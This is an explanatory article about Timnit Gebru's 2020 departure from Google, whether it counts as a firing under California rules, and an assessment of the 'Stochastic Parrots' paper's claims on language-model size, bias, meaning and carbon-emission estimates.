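# Timnit Gebru's exit from Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

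## How did Timnit Gebru leave Google, and was she fired?

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social effects of artificial intelligence. Her job there ended on 2 December 2020, after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names from it. Google said she resigned, but Gebru said Google fired her. The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that joins word sequences by probability, without reference to meaning.

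*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a long WIRED article, gives the fullest account of Gebru's career and exit. Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family, left Ethiopia at 15 during its war with Eritrea, and reached the United States as a refugee. After a Stanford doctorate in computer vision, she joined Microsoft. There, she and Joy Buolamwini, then an MIT student, showed in 2018 that commercial software for detecting the gender of faces worked almost perfectly on white men and badly on Black women. She also co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers. Margaret Mitchell, who had set up Google's Ethical AI team in late 2017, recruited her as co-lead, and Gebru started in September 2018. The team had about a dozen people, including sociologists and anthropologists. Both leaders reported to Samy Bengio, a senior researcher at Google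 Brain, the company's best-known AI lab.

A language model is a system trained to predict missing or following pieces of text. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers whose count is the usual measure of its size. A large language model has very many parameters and is trained on a very large amount of text. Google researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind most such models, in 2017. In 2018 the company built BERT, which was trained on 3.3 billion words, and in October 2019 it told journalists that BERT was helping its search engine interpret long queries. In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, was trained on almost half a trillion words, and could write passable sonnets, jokes and computer code. Search had brought Google $26.3 billion in its latest quarter, Vice reported that December, so a paper about these models' faults bore on the company's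 main source of income.

### From approval to exit

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met without anyone from their team to discuss the future of language models. The same month Gebru asked Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of the new models. Bender had not, and the two decided to write something together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of their team. They ran no new experiments and mostly collected other researchers' findings.

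Google requires an internal review before employees submit a paper to an outside conference. According to Vice, Gebru made her request on 7 October and received approval the next day. VentureBeat (2020), relying on a letter from Google employees, reports that Bengio and a subject expert gave a first approval in September. The formal review more likely took place in October, because the authors had only begun work in September and Google complained that it got only one day's notice. The authors then submitted the paper to a conference on fairness and technology.

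In the week before Thanksgiving, a video meeting appeared in Gebru's calendar about two and a half hours before it began, and nobody would tell her what it was about. In the meeting, Megan Kacholia, a vice president who managed Gebru's manager, gave Gebru until Friday 27 November to retract the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. Gebru recalled Kacholia saying that product leaders and others had found the work unacceptable.

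On Thanksgiving Day, Bengio read Gebru a list of the paper's supposed flaws from a document that Kacholia had told him not to send. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the document's unnamed writers proposed no specific edits. They complained that the paper treated topics "casually" and was too bleak, and they claimed that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls the paper described. The next day, Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper. On Monday 30 November, Kacholia emailed Gebru and asked her to confirm that the paper would be withdrawn or the Google names removed from it.

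Gebru sent two emails on Tuesday 1 December. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her departure would not destabilise her team. The second email, which did not mention resigning, went to Google Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* has the full text. Gebru told colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference", referring to the company's diversity paperwork, and described the order to retract as silencing a marginalised voice. She suggested seeking pressure from outside Google, for example from the Congressional Black Caucus.

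The following evening, while Gebru was travelling, one of her staff messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. She found Kacholia's reply in her personal inbox. Kacholia wrote that Google could not agree to Gebru's conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She said this was because parts of Gebru's message to the women's list showed "behavior inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru announced on Twitter that night that Google had fired her.

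### Dean's account and Gebru's

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave staff the company's version on Thursday 3 December, in an email that Platformer also published. His account and Gebru's are compatible on several points, and the dispute is over what each left out.

Dean wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, when the company required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers. The dates in Vice also show one day's notice. But Dean acknowledged that someone with authority had approved the paper, and few people seem to have followed the two-week rule. Google employees who had gone through the internal records reported in a letter published on 7 December that most approvals came just before a deadline and 41 percent came after it. Gebru said she had warned the public-relations and policy staff before she started writing,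 and for two months had heard nothing from them except requests for updates. Meanwhile, she said, she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for comment. According to Simonite, when Gebru told Dean about the project in October, he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

He also wrote that the authors "were given feedback about why" the paper fell short, chiefly that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Bengio read the feedback aloud to Gebru from what she called "a privileged and confidential document to HR", and she could not learn who had written it. In their letter, the employees complained that the authors had received nothing in writing and had no chance to revise, though the final text was not due for more than a month. Google later told Simonite that it had been secretive partly because it feared Gebru would spread the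 comments around the company.

A complaint about missing citations was unusual. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his own submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review", according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*.

The two sides' accounts of her conditions barely differ. Dean said that she had demanded the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and their exact feedback, and Gebru did ask to know who had reviewed the paper and how. Dean did not tell staff that she had offered to take her name off the paper in return, that Google had ended her employment sooner than she proposed, or that Kacholia had cited her mailing-list message as grounds for doing so. He mentioned that message only to express regret about it and to ask people to continue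 their diversity work. He said of her exit, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google."

It is still unclear who decided to stop the paper and why. One employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". Others suspected a turf war with responsible-AI groups that worked more closely with product teams. Gebru had also clashed with management before. She had joined the 2018 staff walkout over sexual harassment, hired lawyers in a dispute in which she felt Google was failing to defend her, and argued openly about racism and sexism on internal lists. One colleague called her behaviour "very far outside the norm".

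The paper's subject cannot be the whole explanation. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained that company lawyers had changed a different paper on large language models to play down the problems it reported and remove references to Google's own technology. That paper was still published, while Google ordered Gebru to retract hers, which suggests that her standing with her managers also mattered.

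### Resignation or dismissal

Gebru's exit is hard to classify as either a resignation or a dismissal. In an email of 1 December, she said she would leave if Google refused her terms, and Google refused them. But she had not set a date for leaving. She said on Twitter that she had asked to settle "a last date" after her holiday, and Google closed her work account before she got back.

California, where Gebru lived, has written rules for telling a resignation from a firing, for the narrow purpose of deciding whether people who claim unemployment benefits left work voluntarily. *Voluntary Quit VQ 5*, from the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), bases the decision on which side was the "moving party", the one that set off the events that ended the employment. If neither side wants to continue, officials ask who first severed the relationship by word or deed, and give little weight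 to who opened the conversation.

Under a companion guide, California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 135*, an exit becomes a discharge if the employer ends the job before the employee's notice has run out and the employee loses wages as a result. In one case, a worker gave notice on 24 October that she would leave on 15 November, but her employer let her work and paid her only until the end of October. The appeals board held that the employer had discharged her. In another, the employer sent a worker home five days early but paid her to the date she had named, and the board called that a voluntary quit. Because the rule depends on lost pay, and Gebru had named no date from which to measure it, Vice oversimplified when it reported that a worker in her position counts as fired under California law. Dean did not say whether Google paid her for any time after 2 December.

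Google could find some support in the same guide. A worker who resigned effective whenever her employer found a replacement had still quit, even though the employer controlled the timing. By that reasoning, Gebru had announced her departure and left only the date open. But that worker had definitely resigned, and the board has described the employee who becomes the moving party as one who gives a "clear and unequivocal resignation". Gebru had made a conditional offer during a negotiation and might have stayed if Google had proposed a compromise. Mitchell said that Gebru never offered to resign, and Bengio, her manager, knew of no resignation. The guide also has a category for cases in which each side reasonably but wrongly believes that the other ended the employment, which counts as neither a quit nor a discharge. Kacholia's message makes that hard to argue here, because she acknowledged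 that Gebru's email pointed to a later end date, overrode it, and gave a reason to do with conduct, as an employer does when dismissing someone.

"Fired" is therefore the more accurate word for Gebru's exit on 2 December, even though she had raised the possibility of leaving the day before. The firing was not necessarily illegal. Employment in California is at will unless a contract provides otherwise, so an employer may dismiss someone for a bad reason, but not for an illegal one such as race or retaliation for protected complaints. Gebru has said that racism and sexism played a part. In tweets quoted in Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation*, she wrote that she needed to "talk to a lawyer asap", but no court or agency appears to have ruled on her exit. The federal labour board filed a complaint against Google on the same day, and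 VentureBeat mentioned it in its article on her departure, but the complaint concerned two other employees, who had been organising colleagues.

Neither side has changed its position since. Google still maintained in mid-2021 that Gebru had resigned, and as of August 2026 she still described herself on her social-media profile as "fired from Google in 2020". Her memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, may add detail. It is due from Simon & Schuster on 16 February 2027, with a British edition from Verso due on 2 March.

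### What followed at Google

Google Walkout for Real Change, the group behind the 2018 walkout, published a protest letter within a day. By the morning of 4 December it had more than 1,400 signatures, nearly 600 of them from Google staff (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*). VentureBeat reported 1,600 employees and more than 2,600 outsiders by 7 December, and by 15 December the count had risen to over 2,600 employees and 4,300 others (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Some academics also began refusing to review Google's papers for conferences.

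Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wrote to staff that the episode had "seeded doubts and led some in our community to question their place at Google", Alabama Public Radio reported. He apologised for that and promised an investigation. The Ethical AI team wanted more, and on 16 December it sent him a list of demands. Eidelson and Bergen (2020) reported in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* that the team wanted an offer for Gebru to return at a higher level, apologies from Dean and Kacholia, Kacholia's removal from the team's reporting line, and a public commitment to academic integrity.

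Mitchell, the team's other leader, had written a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she thought were discriminatory. Google suspended her on 20 January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, citing breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration of confidential, business-sensitive documents". Her lawyers said that Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. David Baker, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years, resigned over the treatment of Gebru. By June, Bengio had also left for Apple after 14 years at Google.

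Reviewers at the conference had accepted the paper. The version published in March 2021 lists four authors: Bender, Gebru, Bender's graduate student Angelina McMillan-Major, and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell. It omits the three other Google authors, which is consistent with the second of the two choices Kacholia had offered. Including them, the paper had seven authors, which matches Dean's mention of "four fellow Googlers" alongside Gebru. MIT Technology Review had reported six from an early draft.

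Google tightened its research rules. On 23 December, a report in The Verge Today (2020) described a "sensitive topics" review in addition to the standard check for trade secrets. Employees who wanted to test Google's own services for bias had to consult the legal, public-relations and policy teams first. Other sensitive subjects reportedly included China, the oil industry, location data, religion and Israel. Early in 2021 Dean told staff that the inquiry into Gebru's exit was over and that he was sorry the company had not handled her departure "with more sensitivity", but he published no finding on whether she had resigned. He said researchers would get firmer guidance on the company's priorities and executives' performance reviews would take account of progress on diversity, which was close to what Gebru had asked for in her message to the women's list. A Google source told Simonite that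 work on sensitive or commercial topics would now need more input from lawyers and product teams. Marian Croak, an engineering executive who had asked Gebru for a copy of the paper before the dispute began, took charge of a merged responsible-AI organisation.

Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai with questions. The fairness conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a researcher at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. Dean conceded in May 2021 that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

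Gebru stayed out of industry after leaving Google. On 2 December 2021, a year to the day after her exit, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent organisation that she still runs. She told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that American science needed incentives "decoupled from corporations or the military".

Some AI companies have since limited their own power to stop outsiders from publishing. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Anthropic could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. OpenAI let four outside groups publish independently but kept the right to redact confidential information and to ask for delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

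## What does the Stochastic Parrots paper claim?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the paper that Google ordered Gebru to retract. It surveys research in computer science, linguistics and the social sciences, and makes an argument about whether language models need to keep growing.

The authors were reacting to very fast growth. Their list of recent models includes these:

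| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 340 million | 16 GB |
| MegatronLM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| T-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| Switch-C | Google | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

From BERT to Switch-C, the number of parameters rose about 4,600-fold and the amount of training text about 47-fold. Switch-C dates from 2021, so it cannot have been in the draft that Google reviewed.

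"Stochastic Parrots" acknowledges that transformers, unlike an earlier type of network, kept improving as developers made them larger and gave them more text. The paper also mentions compressed models such as DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters and performs about as well as BERT, but notes that making one still takes a great deal of text and computing power.

### Who pays for size

The paper's discussion of environmental impact relies mainly on a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and two colleagues. They estimated that training one Transformer emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The estimate, which later drew a correction, included neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many designs for a model. One training run of BERT's smaller version took about as much energy as a flight across America. Strubell's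 team also estimated that raising an English-to-German translation score by 0.1 points on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches a human one, cost $150,000 in computing.

"Stochastic Parrots" says that once a company puts a model into service, running it may cost far more over time than training it did, so a model that is expensive to train but cheap to run could be the better choice. The paper gives no estimate of running costs and asks other researchers to produce some.

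"Stochastic Parrots" mainly objects that the people who benefit from large language models and the people harmed by them are "not the same people", as Bender put it in UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021). It asks whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, or the 800,000 people whom floods had recently affected in Sudan, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody is building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The financial cost also shuts out researchers without rich employers, which affects which languages get good technology.

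Even if the 284-tonne figure is accurate, it equals what about 57 average people emit in a year, so a single training run could have little effect on the Maldives. The argument depends on how fast training is growing, and "Stochastic Parrots" cites an estimate that the computing used to train the largest models had increased 300,000-fold in six years. The paper recommends that researchers report energy use and judge models partly on efficiency.

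### What gets into the training data

Developers of large models took much of their text from the web. "Stochastic Parrots" argues that even this much text doesn't represent everyone, because people are left out at several stages. A retired gay man who wants to blog about growing old, for example, needs internet access, which is more common among the young and in developed countries. He also has to feel able to stay online. Leslie Kay Jones, whom the paper cites, documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats and left the senders' accounts open.

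A developer can also easily miss a small blog, because few other sites link to it. OpenAI collected the training data for GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, by following links posted on Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI started from a much broader crawl of the web but kept the pages that most resembled those in GPT-2's collection, and added Wikipedia and books. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors have found that only 8.8 to 15 percent are women or girls.

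The last obstacle is the word filter. Google trained Switch-C on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, whose makers removed every page containing any of about 400 banned words. According to Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, developers at the picture library Shutterstock originally compiled the list to avoid suggesting offensive material to users. Most of the words concern sex, and they include "twink", gay slang for a slim young man. The filter removes pornography, but it also removes our blogger's page if he uses the word affectionately.

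"Stochastic Parrots" concludes that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than in the population. Its evidence, which covers who uses certain websites and which pages a filter might remove, does not quite establish that. The people who post links on Reddit are not necessarily the people who wrote the linked pages, and the filter's list of banned words includes racial slurs and terms such as "white power", so it may remove some racist pages too. Nobody had measured the combined effect of all the steps in collecting and filtering the data. There is good evidence for the more modest conclusion that a huge dataset can still be skewed.

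"Stochastic Parrots" also warns of "value-lock", the risk that technology built on a language model will fix in place the attitudes that were current when its training data was written. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and they wrote or revised articles on earlier cases. A model trained before those changes would have learned the older account. The paper argues that even large companies probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough. Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of text, might help, but someone would have to choose that text carefully. And if the press ignores a movement, or reports only its violent moments, training on newer text will not correct the model's account of it.

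### Why bias tests are not enough

By 2020 researchers had plenty of evidence that language models absorb prejudice. Ben Hutchinson and colleagues at Google found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Another team showed that models like GPT-3 could produce abusive sentences from harmless prompts, and found 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data. Hutchinson was one of the three Google researchers missing from the published Stochastic Parrots paper's author list. Bender (2022) names the others as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Mark Díaz in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a set of lecture slides.

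Bender and colleagues value such tests but argue that they cannot find every harm. The measuring tools can themselves be biased. Perspective, a widely used program for scoring how abusive a text is, rated sentences as more abusive if they merely mentioned some marginalised groups. Testers must also know in advance which groups to check. Most studies started from the categories in American discrimination law, such as race and gender, so they could easily miss prejudices that matter in other countries. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Men and women judge online sexual harassment differently, and the #MeToo movement changed many people's views of it, so software with a fixed definition of harm reflects some people's views over others'.

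If tests cannot catch everything, it becomes more important to know what a model learned from. "Stochastic Parrots" warns of "documentation debt", which developers incur when they don't record what is in a dataset as they collect it and it becomes too large to document afterwards. The paper recommends budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget covers. The submitted draft, which VentureBeat quoted in December 2020, was blunter and called reliance on datasets too large to document "inherently risky".

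### Form, meaning and the octopus

The paper's best-known claim is that language models do not understand language. The argument comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller.

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning links a form to something outside language. People speak for a purpose, such as informing someone or getting a window opened, which they call the communicative intent. They write meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which the expression e can evoke the intent i. To understand an expression is to work out i from e.

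Listeners work out what a speaker intends partly from the conventional meaning of the words, which stays the same from one occasion to the next, and partly from what they know about the speaker and the situation. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you have to work out that you should put a hand inside your coat. A language model's training text contains the expressions but neither the intents nor the conventional meanings, so, they argue, the model has nothing from which to learn how expressions connect to either.

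In a thought experiment that illustrates the point, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

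Small talk goes well because it only has to sound coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. O does not know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to respond to similar messages with praise, so O sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she is talking about and cannot help. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

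They make the same point with computer code. In their example, a model is trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but is never shown what any program does when it runs. It is then asked to run one. The test is absurdly unfair, they say, because the training data leave out what the test requires. Bender later put a human in the model's place in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (Bender, 2023), a lecture to a Toronto hospital. The listener is shut in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time but no pictures and no text in any other language. Bender argues that you could learn Thai there only by using outside knowledge, for instance by finding the translation of a book you already know well.

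The claim is limited to systems trained only to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning if its text came with photographs, or with records of whether a conversation succeeded. They also accept a colleague's objection that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should produce from a given input. A learner equipped to recognise these tests would have some access to what the code means.

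They argue that more text would not change anything, because people always have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many responses. This is the weakest step in their argument. It assumes that O can only memorise, but they had earlier allowed it to generalise between words that appear in similar contexts. How far generalisation can go is an empirical question.

The octopus argument also combines a definition with a prediction. If understanding requires a link to things outside language, a system trained only on text has no direct access to that link, however well it performs. The prediction is that such a system will eventually fail in a way that reveals this, as O does with the bear. A model that gave A good advice would be evidence against the prediction, but it would not show whether the definition is right. Bender and Koller come close to acknowledging this. They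 concede that accurate translation learned from separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest that it might show only that translation does not require understanding.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* uses this theory to argue that some research effort was misdirected. BERT had set records on tests meant to measure understanding, but researchers found that it was exploiting accidental clues in the questions. On one test of reasoning about arguments, Bender and Koller report, its score fell to the level of chance after researchers balanced out the telltale words. Gebru and her coauthors sampled papers from three leading language-technology conferences since 2018 and found that about 26 percent cited BERT. They thought some of the effort spent on BERT would have been better directed to other routes to understanding, or to methods that work with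 small, carefully chosen datasets in more languages.

### What makes a model a "stochastic parrot"

According to Weil, Bender coined the phrase "stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means random but following a probability distribution. Bender and colleagues describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. In a later interview (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Unsafe AI for Education*), Bender explained that "stochastic" was meant to show that the repetition is not word for word, and said that the verb "to parrot" was a better source for the metaphor than the bird.

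The passage around the definition denies language models several things that are easy to run together:

- **Communicative intent.** Nothing in the model wants to tell the reader anything. The authors also deny that it has any picture of what the reader is thinking.
- **A model of the world.** The text does not come from an internal representation of how things are, such as where the bear is or what a stick can do.
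- **Reference to meaning.** The model combines forms without connecting them to what they stand for.

A system could have one of these without the others. A weather simulation, for example, contains a model of part of the world but has no intention to communicate. "Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model lacks them because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a good reason to doubt that a language model has intentions, but a much weaker reason to deny that it has a model of the world, since it might build one because doing so helps it predict text. Researchers can investigate this by examining the internal workings of a trained model, which the paper did not do.

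"Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's output seems to make sense because readers supply the meaning. When we read, we automatically imagine a writer with beliefs and purposes, even when no such writer exists.

### From fluent text to harm

"Stochastic Parrots" argues that this habit makes fluent text dangerous. Readers assume that somebody is responsible for the words, but synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for whether it is true. In late 2020 this was still mostly a worry about the future. Bender recalled in the 2025 interview that developers then used language models mainly as parts of larger systems, such as speech transcription, and that she and her co-authors had felt "kind of on thin ice" writing about generated text.

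Some of the harms can occur without anyone intending them. A model that has learned stereotypes or abuse from its training data will reproduce them, hurting readers in the targeted groups and reinforcing other readers' prejudices. If people publish the output, later developers may collect it as training data and pass the bias on. A model can also cause harm as one component of a system that classifies people's documents or expands their search queries, and the people affected may never learn that a language model was involved.

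"Stochastic Parrots" also argues that people could deliberately misuse the fluency of language models. It cites a 2020 study by Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who got GPT-3 to write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Extremists could easily fill a message board with such posts, so that potential recruits would think they had found many like-minded people.

Machine translation carries a different danger because it can distort what a real author meant. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. His arrest is the paper's only example of a specific person being seriously harmed, and it predates BERT and every other model in the table. "Stochastic Parrots" uses it as an analogy to argue that if one short mistranslated phrase can mislead the police, a long and fluent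 mistranslation may give readers even fewer clues that something is wrong.

Large models can also leak personal information from their training data. Nicholas Carlini, the Google researcher who had complained about lawyers' edits, and his co-authors showed that an attacker could extract such information, and that larger models were more vulnerable. Some of it was already public, but "Stochastic Parrots" argues that collecting it and offering another way to find it does further harm. This is the harm in the paper most directly linked to size, because Carlini's experiment compared larger models with smaller ones, while most of the others would apply to any model that writes fluently.

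### What the authors recommend

Most of the paper's advice is about what researchers should do before they build anything. They should estimate the financial and environmental costs, choose data to suit the task, and record where the data came from and why they chose it. For documentation, the paper points to data statements, datasheets and model cards, existing frameworks that Bender, Gebru and Mitchell had helped to create.

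"Stochastic Parrots" also recommends pre-mortems, a business technique in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to possible causes. It also suggests value sensitive design, a family of methods for identifying who will use a technology or be affected by it, learning what those people care about, and designing accordingly. A team might, for instance, consult a panel of people with direct experience of the problem.

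"Stochastic Parrots" considers a drawback of its own advice. Better language models had improved speech recognition, and automatic captions can help deaf people, so holding back on larger models might hurt a group the paper wants to protect. It argues that larger models may not be the only way to improve captions, and that the largest were too slow for live use anyway. If large models did prove essential, the paper says, researchers should look for ways to keep the benefit and limit the harm. It asks whether regulation could help, or watermarking, in which a developer builds a detectable signal into generated text.

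The strongest warning in "Stochastic Parrots" is about machines that convincingly imitate people. The paper calls work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development" and says researchers need to understand its effects on society well enough to prevent foreseeable harm.

"Stochastic Parrots" asks whether ever larger models are necessary, but it doesn't call for a ban or say what size would be too big. It tells researchers to weigh the risks "while pursuing this research direction". However, its rule that developers collect only as much text as their staff can thoroughly document would have made most of the models in the table hard to build.

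The risks described in "Stochastic Parrots" come from people who build and sell language models, people who misuse them, and people who trust what they read. The paper does not list loss of human control over AI as a risk. In the 2023 lecture, Bender listed developments that she and her co-authors had failed to foresee. These included exploitative labour practices, the public's enthusiasm for synthetic text, and the marketing of language models as "everything machines", but not loss of control.

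## How well do Google's objections and the paper's claims hold up?

In the email that Platformer published, Jeff Dean gave two scientific reasons for rejecting the paper. He said that it discussed the environmental impact of large models but "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies", and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. He named no studies in either case.

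Outsiders can only partly check these complaints, because Dean was judging the submitted draft, which its authors kept private. The published version is not a reliable substitute, because its footnotes cite web pages the authors consulted on 18 and 21 January 2021, about seven weeks after Gebru's exit. A study cited in the published version may therefore have been missing from the draft.

Bender gave MIT Technology Review an early draft, in which it counted 128 references. The references covered several efforts to shrink language models and make them cheaper to run, though the authors argued that these had not gone far enough. The draft therefore cited some efficiency research, but it may have missed important studies.

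Dean's complaint about bias holds up better. The references the magazine found were about measuring bias, not reducing it. In the published version, Bender and colleagues explain at length why tests miss some biases and recommend choosing training data more carefully, but they still do not review methods for making an existing model less biased. Google researchers had described one such method, for gender bias in Google Translate, in April 2020.

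Authors can usually fix missing citations in revision. Bender told MIT Technology Review that she was "very open to seeing what other references we ought to be including", and the conference's reviewers had not yet reported. Dean's objections justified asking for changes but were weak grounds for demanding a retraction.

### The 284-tonne mistake

The paper's worst numerical error, which Dean's email did not mention, was its use of an estimate that training one Transformer emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The estimate comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) and was almost 90 times too high.

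The estimate covered a neural architecture search that Google researchers had run to find a better Transformer. Strubell and colleagues did not repeat the search. They knew that it had taken 979 million training steps, and that eight Nvidia P100 chips needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps of a large Transformer, so they scaled up:

979,000,000 ÷ 300,000 × 84 ≈ 274,120 hours

They multiplied this by the chips' power draw, added 58 percent for cooling and other overheads, and got about 656,000 kilowatt-hours. At the average emissions rate for American electricity, that came to 284 tonnes.

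In April 2021, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues from Google and Berkeley, including Dean, published the actual figure. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* reported that the search had used 200 of Google's own chips for 6.8 days and emitted 3.2 tonnes. The Google researchers had compared designs on a small "proxy task" and built only the best ones at full size. Strubell's team had assumed that every step was full size, and so overestimated the energy 18.7-fold even for an average data centre.

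Google's equipment accounts for the remaining factor of about 4.7. Its data centre's overheads added 10 percent to the energy used instead of 58 percent, and its chips did more work for each unit of energy. Cleaner electricity made almost no difference, because both calculations use about 0.43 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

Gebru and her co-authors could hardly have found this error in the published literature. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that the use of proxy tasks was easy to miss, and their correction appeared four months after Gebru left, so it can't be the "subsequent research" Dean meant. But Google had the records, and a reviewer who checked them in autumn 2020 could have given the authors the right number.

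The published paper also misdescribes Strubell's work. It says that Strubell's team "trained" a Transformer using architecture search and that this training emitted the 284 tonnes. A search is closer to a one-off design step, since developers can use the resulting design for many models. Strubell's estimate for training the large Transformer without a search was 192 pounds, or 87 kilograms.

Replacing 284 tonnes with 3.2 does not make the environmental concern disappear, because Patterson's team also calculated the emissions from training five much larger models:

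| Model | Parameters | Share used for each piece of text | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 100% | 232 | 96 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 100% | 86 | 47 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 100% | 1,287 | 552 |
| GShard | 619 billion | 0.25% | 24 | 4.3 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.5 trillion | 0.1% | 179 | 59 |

CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, includes other greenhouse gases. Training GPT-3 emitted nearly twice the mistaken estimate, or about as much as three round trips by a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York.

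The table undermines a different claim, however. Bender and colleagues write that "environmental impact scales with model size", measuring size by parameters. GShard has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but training it produced less than 1 percent of the emissions. GShard is a "sparse" model, which means each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network. The comparison is rough because the models do different jobs, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

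Google researchers had described GShard in June 2020, before work on the Stochastic Parrots paper began. The published version lists GShard and Switch-C as examples of runaway growth without mentioning that they are sparse. Dean's complaint about efficiency was fair on this point.

Google had an obvious stake in the result, but OpenAI and Microsoft gave Patterson's team information about GPT-3, and Strubell suggested including the five large models. Much like Bender and colleagues, the team recommended that researchers report their energy use and that conferences reward efficiency.

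### Energy use since the dispute

Patterson and colleagues reported that training all four of the Google models in the table took less than 0.005 percent of the energy the company used in 2019. They also wrote that the "long-feared explosion" in energy use had not happened. Research they cited showed that the world's data centres used only 6 percent more energy than in 2010, although their computing capacity had grown by 550 percent.

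Later figures undermine that reassurance. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total, and that their consumption had been growing by about 12 percent a year. It expected consumption to more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Data centres do much besides AI, but the agency identified AI as the main reason for the expected growth.

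Training emissions have risen for some models. Meta put the emissions from training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, at 8,930 tonnes before counting its clean energy purchases, which is 16 times the figure for GPT-3. Training Llama 4 Maverick, a sparse model of about the same size that Meta released in 2025, emitted 645 tonnes, excluding emissions from the larger model that Meta used to help train it.

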